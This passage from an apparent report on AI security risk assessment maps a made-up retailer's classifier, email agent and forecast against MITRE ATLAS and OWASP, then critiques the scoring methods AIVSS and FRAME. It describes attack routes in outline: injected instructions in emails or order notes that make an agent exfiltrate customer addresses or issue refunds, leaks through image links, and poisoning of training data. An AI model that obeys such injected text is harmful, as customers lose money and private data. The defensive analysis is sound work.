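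Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, argue that official guidelines such as NIST's identify the main threats but leave system owners to decide which matter most. They have an interest in pointing this out, because they propose a method to fill the gap. Their claim is about NIST's taxonomy of attacks, and it is fair because the taxonomy describes how attacks work and how to reduce them, but not which one a particular retailer should worry about.

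It also holds for the other instruments, though most of them do put something in order.

| Instrument | What it puts in order |
| --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | AI systems, by whether they are high-risk |
| NIST's draft profile | Security outcomes, with priorities from 1 to 3 |
| ETSI's standard | Principles, by phase of the system's life |
| UK rules on banks' model risk | Models, by materiality and complexity |

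A bank with 200 models can therefore get official help choosing which ten to examine first, but it then has to decide for itself whether to start with evasion, extraction or poisoning attacks.

Regulators have good reasons to let a system's owner decide how to rank these attacks. The ranking depends on what outsiders can reach and what the system can do, and a regulator rarely knows either. Nobody has reliable figures on how often these attacks happen, so a universal ranking would be a guess, and companies might follow it without checking whether it suited them.

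But the owner often doesn't know enough to decide. Appel notes that using the NIST and MITRE frameworks takes a high level of training that is often missing in practice. A company with one data scientist and no security team could follow the guidance carefully and still not know where to begin.

Regulators could publish a default ranking of attacks for each common type of system, rather than one ranking for everyone. Prompt injection would come first for an agent that reads outside email and can send messages, while tampering by insiders would come first for a sales forecast that only employees see. Companies could change the order if they had a reason to. NIST may be moving in this direction. It is writing more detailed controls for particular uses, including generative AI and AI agents, and people at the January workshop suggested risk-based guidance and use cases.

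### Does compliance lead to testing?

A legal duty to test could solve some of the problems that keep companies from testing, such as tight budgets and confusion over who is responsible. It gives managers a reason to ask for money and companies a reason to put somebody in charge. It can also help suppliers that already test, because rivals can no longer undercut them by skipping the tests.

This argument is plausible but hard to check. Article 15's duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet compare how much companies test before and after they take effect. Some companies may have started testing early, but those may be the ones that would have tested anyway.

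The opposing view is that compliance rewards companies for producing documents. Synack's *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline* argues that policies describe what a company intends, while testing produces evidence. Synack sells security testing, so it benefits if companies agree. But the distinction is correct, because a policy against prompt injection does not stop a chatbot from following an injected instruction.

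Experience with ordinary software also suggests that companies write requirements down and then fail to check them. A 2021 literature review cited by Appel lists failure to validate security requirements as a common problem, with a frequency of 40%. Documenting AI models is also difficult because people who are not experts in machine learning often do it, and tools that write the documentation automatically can introduce errors. A company could generate a convincing security section for each model and answer yes to every question on a checklist without checking that the requirements were met.

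Testing can put a company at a disadvantage if an assessor looks only at paperwork. A company that attacks its own chatbot will probably find weaknesses, which it then has to record and fix or explain. A competitor that only writes a policy may look safer because it has no recorded failures.

Appel considers even low-quality documentation better than none, and proposes adding a section on security to the standard forms that describe models and datasets. The lender in the example could not start assessing its supplier without records of the training data and earlier tests.

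Whether compliance leads to more testing will depend largely on what regulators, auditors and customers ask to see. If they ask only for a policy, companies will mostly just write one. They could instead ask which attacks a company tried, how many attempts succeeded, what it changed as a result and whether it then repeated the test.

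## Mapping which systems can be attacked, by whom and how

The first step of a risk assessment, usually called mapping, is to find out which AI systems a company has and how an outsider could reach each one. The company can't test its systems against attack until it knows this. Mapping produces a list of the systems and a threat model for each, which is a description of who might attack, what they can reach, what they know and what they want.

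Suppose an online retailer has three AI systems. (The company and its numbers are invented.)

- The return-fraud classifier reads customers' claims for refunds on returned goods and reveals only its decision, approve or refuse. The retailer retrains it every month on past claims.
- The service agent runs on a language model rented from a supplier. It reads customers' email, opens order records, writes replies and issues refunds of up to $200. Larger refunds go to an employee.
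- The demand forecast predicts how much stock to buy and uses only internal sales records.

### Listing the systems

The retailer knows about all three systems because it chose to build or buy them, but other AI systems are easier to miss. *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security company Expel, advises listing every model, training pipeline and AI feature in use, including those that run on another company's model. That last group can be large. Of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed in 2020, 16 built their models with ready-made toolkits, 10 used a cloud provider's AI services and only two started from scratch.

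Companies often leave AI in purchased software off their list of AI systems because nobody decided to adopt it. A supplier's routine update might add an email summariser or a feature that scores job applicants. Whoever keeps the list therefore has to read release notes and ask suppliers about AI features.

Tools that staff use without approval are harder to find. An employee might paste complaints into a public chatbot, or install a browser assistant that reads every page they open, including the customer database. Expense claims and network logs will reveal some of these tools. Asking staff will probably reveal more, as long as they don't get into trouble for answering honestly.

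Each entry on the list needs an owner and a few facts. The AI Exchange, a free guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), has a decision tree to work out which threats apply. According to Snyk's *OWASP AI Exchange*, its questions cover whether the system is generative, whether it looks up documents before answering, who hosts the model, whether the inputs are sensitive and whether the outputs trigger actions. A company can record the answers in a spreadsheet, and they will already differ between the retailer's agent and its forecast.

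### Following the data in and out

The next step is to diagram what enters and leaves each system. *Threat Modeling in the Age of AI* (2024), a conference talk, recommends starting with where data flows, where it came from and who governs it.

The retailer should mark every input to the agent that someone outside the company wrote or chose. Claims and emails are obvious examples, but order records also contain text from customers, such as gift messages and delivery notes. The agent reads this text whenever it opens a record, so an attacker could hide instructions in an order. A diagram that labels the order database "internal" would miss this route.

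The classifier assesses each claim when it arrives and is trained on it the following month. If the retailer records claims as honest unless somebody disputes them, a fraudster whose claim gets through also trains the classifier to treat similar claims as honest.

The retailer should also mark which of each system's outputs take effect without a person checking them. The classifier's approval triggers a refund. The agent sends email and moves money. The forecast may only give a buyer a number to consider, or it may place orders itself, in which case a wrong number could do much more damage. An engineer interviewed by Kumar and colleagues asked, "If system is spoofed, what is the worst possible outcome?" The retailer can ask this about each arrow that leaves a system.

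### Who would attack, and what they can reach

Several kinds of people have a reason to attack the retailer:

- A dishonest customer wants a refund for goods they kept. They know only how the shop has treated them before, though they can read other people's tips online.
- An organised group wants the same thing on a larger scale, and can spread its attempts over many accounts.
- Someone looking for a particular person, such as a former partner who has moved, wants a delivery address. One success is enough.
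- A competitor might want the retailer to buy the wrong stock, and a wholesaler might want it to buy too much.
- An employee or contractor could change the records used for training or raise the agent's refund limit.

For a retailer, customers deserve a category of their own. In their survey of access to AI systems, Grosse and colleagues (2023) grouped clients with employees as having access within a company, and treated third parties separately. That grouping would hide the most likely attackers here, because customers have the same access as employees to some parts of the system but no more loyalty to the retailer than a stranger has. In the table below, an outsider is anyone who doesn't work for the retailer or its suppliers, including customers.

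| System | Training data | Inputs | Parameters | Outputs | Tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return-fraud classifier | Indirectly, because past claims become training data | Yes, by filing a claim | No | Only the decision | None |
| Service agent | Not through the retailer; unknown for the supplier | Yes, by email or through text in an order | No, unless the supplier has published the model | Yes, in replies | Indirectly, by getting the agent to use them |
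| Demand forecast | Indirectly, by buying goods | Indirectly, by buying goods | No | No | None |

Several of these cells need more than a yes or no, so whoever fills in the table should ask whether an outsider can influence something as well as whether they can open it. An outsider can't open the retailer's training data but can add to it, which may be enough to poison it. Similarly, nobody outside the company can log in to the refund tool, but anyone can write to an agent that can use it.

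### Matching the systems to known techniques

Once the retailer knows what outsiders can reach, it can look up what attackers do with that kind of access. Kumar and colleagues called in 2020 for a searchable collection of attacks on machine learning, preferably as an extension of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary hacking methods. The following year, MITRE released ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

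ATLAS sorts attacks into tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, which are ways to achieve them. By August 2026 it had 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 more specific sub-techniques, according to Expel. The retailer can start with one harmful outcome and work out the steps that lead to it, without reading the whole list. For example, an attacker who wants to steal an address emails the agent an instruction (prompt injection). The agent then opens another customer's record ("AI Agent Tool Invocation") and emails the contents to the attacker ("Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation"). The retailer could block or notice the attack at any of these steps.

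Drawing several attacks this way can also show which steps they share. MITRE (2026) mapped activity around OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. At the retailer, stealing an address and stealing a refund both depend on the agent obeying text from a customer and having wide permissions. The retailer can't do much to stop the agent from obeying that text, but it can restrict the agent's permissions.

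MITRE also labels each technique by the strength of the evidence for it. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. The "feasible" label shows that some ATLAS entries have only academic evidence, although Expel describes ATLAS as based on documented incidents and red-team findings rather than theory. A short-staffed company could reasonably begin with the realized techniques. However, one incident anywhere in the world is enough for that label, and a technique may lack it only because victims didn't notice the attacks.

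Much of what could go wrong at the retailer is outside ATLAS. If an attacker steals an employee's password and raises the refund limit, the relevant techniques are in ATT&CK. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends using ATLAS for the steps that exploit the model and ATT&CK for the steps around them, such as abusing stolen credentials. Neither catalogue covers how often return fraudsters strike or how much they take. The retailer's fraud team is a better source for that and should help draw the map.

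### What the OWASP lists add

OWASP publishes two lists that are much shorter than ATLAS. Its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, which OWASP (2026) updated in August, covers applications built on large language models. The entries, in order, are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in how a system stores and searches reference documents), and improper output handling.

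Not all ten entries are attacks. Prompt injection and poisoning are, while sensitive information disclosure is something an attack can lead to. Excessive agency is a design weakness in which a model has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. Misinformation usually involves no attacker, so it shouldn't take up time meant for attacks.

According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote among practitioners counts for three quarters of the list's ranking and incident data for one quarter. The data came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which OWASP could classify 6,639. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

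That may be part of the reason, but the data would also fit a simpler explanation. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in particular products, so a weakness shared by every language model is hard to record in them. They would also miss injections that victims never noticed. A better reason for the retailer to put prompt injection high on its own list is that strangers can write to its agent.

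The list has a larger gap for this retailer, because its classifier and forecast are not language models. If the retailer used only this list, it would assess just one of its three systems. The AI Exchange also covers other kinds of machine learning. An older version of the OWASP guide advises readers to go through its threats and drop those whose impact can't occur in their case. For example, a model trained on data that isn't about individuals can't reveal who was in its training data.

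OWASP has a separate list for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced it in December 2025 and gives a known case for most entries. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition of OWASP's language-model list is the first to distinguish a model that is a component of an application from one that acts, and that OWASP says neither list is complete alone.

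Three entries clearly apply to the service agent. An email could redirect it to the attacker's purpose (agent goal hijack; the list's example is EchoLeak), get it to issue a refund that isn't owed (tool misuse), or exploit its account's access to every order in the shop (identity and privilege abuse). A fourth entry, human-agent trust exploitation, applies to the employee who handles refunds above $200. If that employee relies on the agent's summary of the case, an attacker who can influence the summary could get one of these refunds approved.

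The retailer can rule out other entries by checking them against its drawing. The agent runs no code, so unexpected code execution doesn't apply. It works alone, so there are no messages between agents to forge. It keeps no memory from one email to the next, so memory poisoning isn't a risk for now, but it would become one if the retailer let the agent write notes into order records that it reads later. "Rogue agents" covers misbehaviour that may not involve an attacker.

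The list is also coarse in places. *MCP-38* (2026) covers threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. One such threat is a tool that is harmless when a company approves it but changes later. This threat fits several of OWASP's agent categories, so two employees could file the same problem under different headings, or each could assume that the other had recorded it.

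### Which threats to carry forward

The retailer can now decide which threats to examine more closely. It should record its reason for each decision, including any decision to drop a threat.

| System | Threat | Decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | Evasion by trying different claims | Carry forward | Customers choose what they write and see the decision |
| Classifier | Poisoning, including a planted backdoor | Carry forward | Claims become training data every month |
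| Classifier | Model extraction | Drop | Each query needs an order, and a copy would mainly help with evasion |
| Classifier | Membership inference | Drop | It would reveal little more than that someone had returned something |
| Agent | Prompt injection to get a refund | Carry forward | Anyone can email the agent, and it can pay |
| Agent | Prompt injection to get another customer's details | Carry forward | The agent can open order records and send replies |
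| Agent | Backdoor in the supplier's model | Ask the supplier | The retailer can't inspect the model or its training data |
| Forecast | Distortion through large purchases | Keep as a routine check | Outsiders can add sales, but at a cost |
| Forecast | Evasion by altered inputs, extraction, membership inference | Drop | Outsiders can't enter data directly or see the outputs |
| All three | White-box attacks by outsiders | Drop for now | Outsiders have no known access to the parameters |

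It is safe to leave out extraction attacks on the forecast, because the people who might attempt them never see its outputs. Leaving out membership inference against the classifier is a judgement call, because the training data concerns real people. A retailer that sold medical products would have to include it, since a return could reveal an illness.

An outsider can affect the forecast only by making large purchases. A competitor could buy hundreds of garden chairs in March so that the forecast predicts high demand, then return them. Free returns would make this much cheaper. It is still an odd way to hurt a rival, and if the retailer's buyer checks unusual orders before restocking, they would probably catch it. The retailer can also exclude returned goods from its sales records, which would improve the forecast even without an attack.

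Employees and contractors could have more access than the table shows. The retailer should check who can edit past claims, change the agent's limit or copy a model file. These are mostly questions about ordinary access controls, so its IT staff can answer them without knowing how the models work.

An attacker could also run up the retailer's bill by sending the agent emails that are expensive to process, which OWASP includes under unbounded consumption. The retailer doesn't need to assess this threat in detail if it can set a spending cap in an afternoon. It should also fix other threats without a detailed assessment when the fix takes less work than the analysis.

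The written reasons matter most when something changes. If the product team shows customers a fraud score instead of a yes or no, extraction becomes easier, and the retailer can see at once that its reason for dropping that threat no longer holds.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

The service agent needs separate treatment because it can read private data, takes in text from strangers, and can send information out of the company. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". It makes data theft possible, and an attacker can keep trying different wordings. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) overstates this slightly by calling the combination a "deterministic root" of prompt injection exploitability, since a model may ignore any particular injected instruction.

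The danger comes from letting one agent open orders, read customers' email and reply. The agent needs each of these permissions for its job, so an employee who went through the access table one permission at a time could reasonably approve all three. Somebody therefore has to review the system as a whole.

A company that lists only an agent's tools can miss other channels through which data could leak. Invicti notes that the 2026 edition of OWASP's list now covers programs that automatically fetch outside material mentioned in a model's output. Suppose an employee opens the agent's summary of a case in a browser. An injected instruction could have made the agent include an image link that points to the attacker's server and contains a customer's address. The browser requests the image, and the attacker reads the address in the server's log, even though the agent sent no email.

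Taking away one of the three parts stops this kind of theft. The agent has to read text from strangers, because its job is to answer customers. But the retailer could let it open only the orders of the customer who wrote in, and send replies only to the email address on the order. Ordinary software around the model has to enforce both rules, because an attacker's text could override them if they were only written into the agent's instructions.

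The trifecta is a test for leaks, so removing one part of it would not make the agent safe from other attacks. An attacker needs only untrusted text and a tool that pays to get an undeserved refund, and the thief who emptied Grok's wallet didn't need any private data either. A company that used the trifecta as its only test would approve an agent that can give away money as long as it can't read secrets.

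A company can also create the combination by accident. An assistant that searches internal documents for employees may receive nothing from outsiders until someone lets it read incoming email, and that person may work in a different department from whoever drew the map. New connections to an agent are therefore worth reviewing even when they look like minor changes to settings.

### Where mapping fails

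The most obvious failure is leaving a system off the list. A complete threat model for three systems doesn't cover a fourth that the marketing department signed up for last month. A company can't prove that its list is complete, but it can check whether the list is improving. If every search still turns up several unknown tools, the list is probably missing more.

The map can also become outdated when suppliers change their products without telling anyone. The agent's model provider might switch to a newer version that responds differently to injected text, or a tool might change as *MCP-38* describes. The retailer would still see the same product name and price. Like the lender with its credit model, the retailer can catch some of these changes by running a saved set of test inputs.

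The catalogues change as well. ATLAS had 66 techniques in MITRE's September 2025 update and 101 by August 2026. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now publishes updates every month. These help companies keep up with new methods, particularly against agents, but a longer catalogue doesn't mean that attacks have become more common. Reassessing every system after every update would leave a company little time for other work. It seems more realistic to read the new entries a few times a year and look only for those that match the access table.

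OWASP's risk labels also change between editions. LLM07 was system prompt leakage in the 2025 list but is misinformation in the 2026 list, where the older entry is now LLM08, with a new name and a wider scope. A risk register entry that reads only "LLM07: accepted" could refer to either of two unrelated risks, so each entry should include the year of the list.

ATLAS doesn't rank its techniques by how much they matter to a particular company. OWASP ranks risks for language-model applications in general, so a company that checks only the top five could miss one that matters to it. For example, improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth in 2026, even though OWASP widened it to include the automatic fetching that could leak an address from the retailer's agent.

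## Scoring and ranking the threats

After mapping, the retailer has a list of threats but no order in which to deal with them. Three kinds of method can rank them. A likelihood-impact grid uses rough judgements of how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do. A severity score, adapted from the way security teams rate flaws in ordinary software, gives each weakness a number from 0 to 10. FRAME, proposed by Shapira and colleagues, calculates a score for each attack from a questionnaire and the results of published experiments.

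| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Which of the retailer's systems it suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood-impact grid | Two judgements for each threat | A cell in the grid, or a small whole number | All three |
| OWASP's scoring system for agents | A severity score for the flaw, ten ratings of the agent, whether an exploit exists, and the strength of the defences | A score from 0 to 10 and a severity band | The service agent |
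| FRAME | 33 answers about one system and one attacker, plus success rates from research papers | A score from 0 to 10 for each of 78 attacks | The classifier and the forecast |

Only the grid takes into account how often anyone is likely to try an attack. The other two measure how easy an attack would be and how much harm it would do, so an attack that nobody attempts can still score high.

### The likelihood-impact grid

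A grid has likelihood along one side and impact along the other, usually with three to five levels each. The company places every threat in a cell and deals first with the cells where both are high. Many companies also number the levels and multiply each threat's likelihood by its impact. Researchers have also used grids for attacks on models. Shapira and colleagues cite a survey of network security that mapped attacks by likelihood and severity.

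The retailer might rate its four main threats like this, with 3 as the highest level. (The ratings are invented.)

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion of the return-fraud classifier | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Prompt injection to get a refund | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Prompt injection to get another customer's details | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Poisoning of the classifier | 1 | 3 | 3 |

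This takes an hour and needs no special knowledge, but the multiplication can mislead. The levels only show order, so a 3 is not necessarily three times as bad as a 1. Suppose one threat occurs ten times a year and costs $500 each time, while another occurs once in ten years and costs $1 million. With three levels, the first probably scores 3 × 1 and the second 1 × 3, so they tie, even though the first costs an average of $5,000 a year and the second $100,000.

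A grid can also put threats in the wrong order. A third threat that happens once a year and costs $20,000 might fall in the middle of both scales and score 4. It would rank above the million-dollar threat, although its average yearly cost is a fifth as high.

Small changes in judgement can also change the ranking. If a colleague rates the likelihood of a leak of customer details as 2 instead of 1, that threat moves from joint last to joint first. People interpret words such as "likely" differently, so the company should define each level, for example as "at least once a month". The top level of impact needs particular attention because it has no upper limit. Giving someone's address to a violent former partner would score the same 3 as a month of bad refund decisions.

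### Severity scores adapted from software flaws

Security teams rank flaws in ordinary software with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A flaw's CVSS score, from 0 to 10, reflects how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. Version 4.0 rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to the systems connected to it. OWASP considers the rating for connected systems particularly important for agents, because an attacker who controls an agent can reach whatever its tools can reach.

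CVSS works best for a specific flaw in a specific product. A language model's tendency to follow injected text is more general, so whoever scores it has to define the flaw and judge how severe it would be in the deployment being assessed.

Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced an adaptation for agents in March 2026. The Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with the CVSS score, *C*, and adds an "uplift" for what the agent can do:

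uplift = (10 − *C*) × (*F* ÷ 10) × *T*

score = (*C* + uplift) × *M*

*F* is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1. They cover the agent's autonomy, tools, use of natural language, awareness of its surroundings, unpredictability, opacity, memory, ability to change identity, links to other agents and ability to modify itself. *T* is 1 if criminals already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has published a working exploit or a detailed description of one, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

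The retailer's service agent issues refunds on its own and acts directly on natural language, so it gets 1 for each of those factors. Its limited tools, narrow use of context, some unpredictability and incomplete logs might rate 0.5 each. It gets 0 for the other four factors because it has no memory between emails, a fixed identity, no contact with other agents and no power to change itself. This makes *F* 4. If we assume a CVSS score of 6.0 for prompt injection, an invented figure, and a published exploit exists, the uplift is 4 × 0.4 × 0.97 = 1.55. The final score is 7.6 with weak defences, 6.3 with partial ones and 5.1 with strong ones.

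The ten ratings are a useful checklist, because they prompt a company to ask about memory and permissions that a CVSS score might overlook. They do much less to rank the threats to a single agent. Let *k* be (*F* ÷ 10) × *T*. The score can then be rewritten as

score = *M* × (10*k* + (1 − *k*) × *C*)

The ten factors describe the agent, so *F* will be much the same for each of its flaws. If *T* and *M* are also the same, the flaws stay in their CVSS order and their scores move closer together. If the retailer's agent had a second flaw with a CVSS score of 4.0, that flaw would score 6.3, compared with 7.6 for the first. OWASP says its system can change the CVSS order considerably, but this will mostly happen when a company compares flaws in different agents.

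OWASP describes the scores as ordinal, meaning that they rank the threats but don't measure how far apart they are, and advises against averaging them. It also recommends treating scores in the same severity band as equal. A 9.4 and a 9.7 are both "critical" and deserve the same priority, while a 6.8 and a 7.2 fall into different bands, "medium" and "high".

This advice is sensible but creates two difficulties. A difference of 0.4 can matter if it crosses the edge of a band, while the difference of 0.8 between 7.2 and 8.0 has no effect. The formula also adds and multiplies CVSS scores as if the distances between them were meaningful. The project's members agreed on 0.67 as a provisional minimum for *M*, and OWASP plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their defences work.

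The calculation does not include the amount of money at risk. If the retailer raised the agent's refund limit from $200 to $2,000, all ten ratings could stay the same. The CVSS score might not change either, because CVSS rates harm to integrity in broad categories.

OWASP's lists also rank threats differently. Prompt injection is first in the Top 10 for LLM Applications. The AIVSS document ranks ten agent risks from most to least severe, based on expert judgment, and puts "Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation" last. The lists cover different systems and divide the risks differently, but a company could use them to justify opposite priorities.

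OWASP is also working on a decision tree based on an existing method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. Users answer questions about a flaw, and their answers lead to an action, such as fixing it now or waiting. This might suit a small company better than a score, since it mainly needs to know what to do.

### How FRAME calculates a score

FRAME is for people who know their system well but have not studied adversarial machine learning. Shapira and colleagues released it as a preprint in August 2025. The user answers a questionnaire, and software completes the rest of the assessment.

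The questionnaire has 33 questions, which the user answers separately for each type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee. Eleven questions ask how serious various outcomes would be, such as an attacker getting wrong answers for chosen inputs. Another 18 ask about conditions that help or hinder an attack, such as what the model reveals and how easily the attacker could change the training data. The last four cover the type of model, its task, its data and the field it works in. ChatGPT rewrites the questions to suit the system, so a question about "inputs" might become one about product reviews.

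FRAME converts the answers about outcomes and conditions into numbers between 0 and 1. It then goes through a list of 78 attacks. For each one, the researchers have recorded which conditions matter and which kinds of harm follow.

The feasibility of an attack *a* is the product of the scores for its conditions:

*F*(*a*) = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ

If an attack depends on two conditions that each score 0.6, its feasibility is 0.36. FRAME calculates feasibility separately for digital attacks, such as sending a file, and physical ones, such as putting a sticker on a road sign.

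Products of many small numbers quickly become tiny, so FRAME takes logarithms and stretches the results to fill the range from 0 to 1:

*N*(*a*) = (log(*F*(*a*) + *ε*) − min) ÷ (max − min)

Here min and max are the lowest and highest logarithms among the attacks on the list. The small constant *ε* is needed because zero has no logarithm. The easiest attack always gets 1 and the hardest gets 0.

FRAME next estimates how often the attack succeeds, using results from research papers. If some papers tested the same attack on a similar system, it uses only those. Otherwise it loosens the matching criteria step by step and takes a weighted average in which closer matches count for more. For example, if closer matches show 90% success with a weight of 3 and looser ones show 50% with a weight of 1, the estimate is 80%.

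Multiplying the normalised feasibility by this success rate gives the likelihood *L* that the attack works if somebody tries it. FRAME combines the digital and physical versions as 1 − (1 − *L*digital) × (1 − *L*physical), so likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.2 become 0.6. It then multiplies by the impact *I*, which comes from the answers about harm:

*S*(*a*) = 10 × *L*(*a*) × *I*(*a*), up to a maximum of 10

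Two rules remove attacks that are impossible against the system. White-box attacks score zero unless the attacker has complete knowledge of the model or full access to its workings. Attacks that need the model's numerical scores get zero if the model outputs only decisions, as the retailer's classifier does. Finally, ChatGPT writes a short scenario for each of the top five attacks to show the owner what it would look like in practice.

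### The trial on six deployed systems

Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six systems that organisations were already using. Three came from online shopping: one scored product reviews, one chose the best picture for a catalogue and one judged whether products matched a search. The others filtered malicious email, directed traffic in a mobile network and controlled a communications satellite's beams.

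People who worked on each system filled in the questionnaire and then said whether they agreed that the top five attacks were the most serious. Three experts in adversarial machine learning also read about each system and FRAME's ranking, then agreed on joint ratings after discussion. They rated FRAME's overall accuracy 9 out of 10 on average, from 8 for the picture ranker and the product search to 10 for the mobile network and the satellite.

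The results for the review-scoring system show what a user of FRAME gets. The attacker could pose as a buyer to post reviews, and wanted to make a bad review appear near the top of the page or a useful one disappear. FRAME gave its highest score, 5.984, to evasion by trial and error, in which the attacker posts several versions of a review and checks where each one appears. Evasion using a substitute model came second at 5.593. Two attacks that slow the system down scored 2.849 and 2.737, and model extraction scored 2.682. (One chart in the paper attaches these scores to the wrong attacks.) The system's owners agreed with the order. They thought manipulated rankings would damage the platform's credibility, while users or administrators would quickly notice a slowdown.

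This ranking is reasonable, but the trial is weak evidence that FRAME works. Only three experts took part, and they gave a joint answer, so their ratings amount to one opinion. They also saw the ranking before they judged it, and a plausible list is easy to agree with, particularly when it comes with a convincing scenario for each attack. The researchers could have asked each expert to rank the attacks before seeing FRAME's ranking, then compared the results.

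The owners' agreement with the ranking is partly circular, because FRAME used their own ratings of how serious each outcome would be to produce it. An owner who rates wrong answers as very serious and slowdowns as minor will tend to get a list with evasion near the top, and will probably approve of it.

The trial also didn't compare FRAME with a simpler method. FRAME ranked trial-and-error evasion first for five of the six systems and a backdoor first for the other, the mobile network. Always putting evasion first would have given the same top attack for those five systems.

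The experts found one real gap, the lack of a question about how many queries an attack needs. They recommended adding one because a company that monitors its system is more likely to notice an attack that needs many queries. Adding it could lower the score of trial-and-error evasion, the attack that FRAME most often ranked first.

### Checking the formulas with numbers

The formula that the paper gives for impact is wrong. It multiplies together (1 − severity) for each kind of harm:

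*I*(*a*) = (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × …

For an attack that causes two harms with severities of 0.8 and 0.5, this gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. More severe harms make the result smaller, and a harmless attack gets the maximum impact of 1. But Shapira and colleagues write that impact should increase with the number and severity of the harms. Subtracting the product from 1 has that effect, and gives 0.9 in this example.

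The published scores suggest that the mistake is in the paper but not in the software. Trial-and-error evasion scored 7.48 for both the email filter and the picture ranker, and 5.984 for both the review scorer and the product search. The lower score is exactly 0.8 times the higher one, which fits the corrected formula if the owners of the first two systems rated the severity at 1 and the owners of the other two rated it at 0.8. With the formula in the paper, a severity of 1 would have reduced the score to zero. A company that builds its own version from the paper should use the corrected formula.

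The second problem is in the normalisation and is harder to fix. Suppose the retailer considers three attacks on its classifier, with invented feasibilities of 0.36 for evasion, 0.10 for poisoning and 0.09 for extraction. (The retailer dropped extraction during mapping, but FRAME would still score it.) The last column below adds a fourth, impossible attack, with *ε* set to 0.000001.

| Attack | Feasibility | Normalised, three attacks | Normalised, with an impossible attack added |
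| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poisoning | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Extraction | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

Poisoning has gone from nearly impossible to nearly as easy as evasion, although neither the classifier nor the attacker has changed. Extraction gets 0 when only three attacks are on the list, even though it is almost as feasible as poisoning. The scores also depend on *ε*, and if it were 0.001, poisoning would get about 0.78 in the last column.

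This can change the ranking. Suppose evasion succeeds 70% of the time and has an impact of 0.4, because each success costs one refund. Poisoning succeeds 50% of the time and has an impact of 0.8, because it affects many decisions. With three attacks on the list, evasion scores 2.8 and poisoning 0.3. Adding the attack that nobody can carry out raises poisoning to 3.6, so the retailer would deal with poisoning first.

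FRAME's full list of 78 attacks will often include some with zero feasibility, so its scores will tend to resemble the last column. The possible attacks then score within a narrow range near the top, and their order depends largely on published success rates and the owner's opinions about harm. The retailer can check for this by also ranking the attacks by the plain product *F*(*a*) instead of *N*(*a*). In this example, evasion would score 1.0 and poisoning 0.4, whether or not the list included the impossible attack.

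The plain product has its own weakness. Each additional condition lowers it, so the result depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the conditions. If every condition scores 0.8, an attack with four conditions gets 0.41 and one with eight gets 0.17. An attack that needs more things to go right should be harder, but splitting one question about access to training data into two similar ones would make poisoning look less feasible without making it any harder.

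The third mistake concerns defences. To show how FRAME could account for them, Shapira and colleagues recalculated the review scores for a model retrained on manipulated examples. They multiplied each evasion score by 30%, the share of attacks that still succeed after retraining. The main evasion score fell from 5.984 to 1.795 and the other from 5.593 to 1.678. The two attacks that slow the system down then ranked highest.

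The original score already includes a success rate. Retraining should replace that rate, so the correct calculation for a digital attack is

new score = old score × (new success rate ÷ old success rate)

If an attack scores 6.0 with a success rate of 0.8, a defence that lowers the rate to 0.3 should bring the score down to 2.25. The paper's method gives 1.8, which overstates the benefit. It even cuts the score to 4.8 for a defence that does nothing, when the success rate stays at 0.8 and the score should stay at 6.0.

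The mistake probably did not change the ranking of the review attacks. If trial-and-error evasion originally succeeded 74.8% of the time, as the repeated scores suggest, its corrected score is 2.4, still below the 2.682 for extraction. In a closer case, the same mistake could lead a company to think it had dealt with its main threat. The calculation also leaves out the drop in accuracy on normal inputs that retraining often causes.

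### Comparing scores between systems

A model with a FRAME score of 7 is not necessarily in more danger than one with a score of 5, because normalisation gives the easiest attack on each system a feasibility of 1, however hard that attack is. For example, an outsider can influence the retailer's demand forecast only by buying large quantities of goods, which might have a feasibility of 0.02 before normalisation. If that is the easiest attack on the forecast, normalisation raises its feasibility to 1, the same as for evading the classifier, which anyone can attempt by filing a claim.

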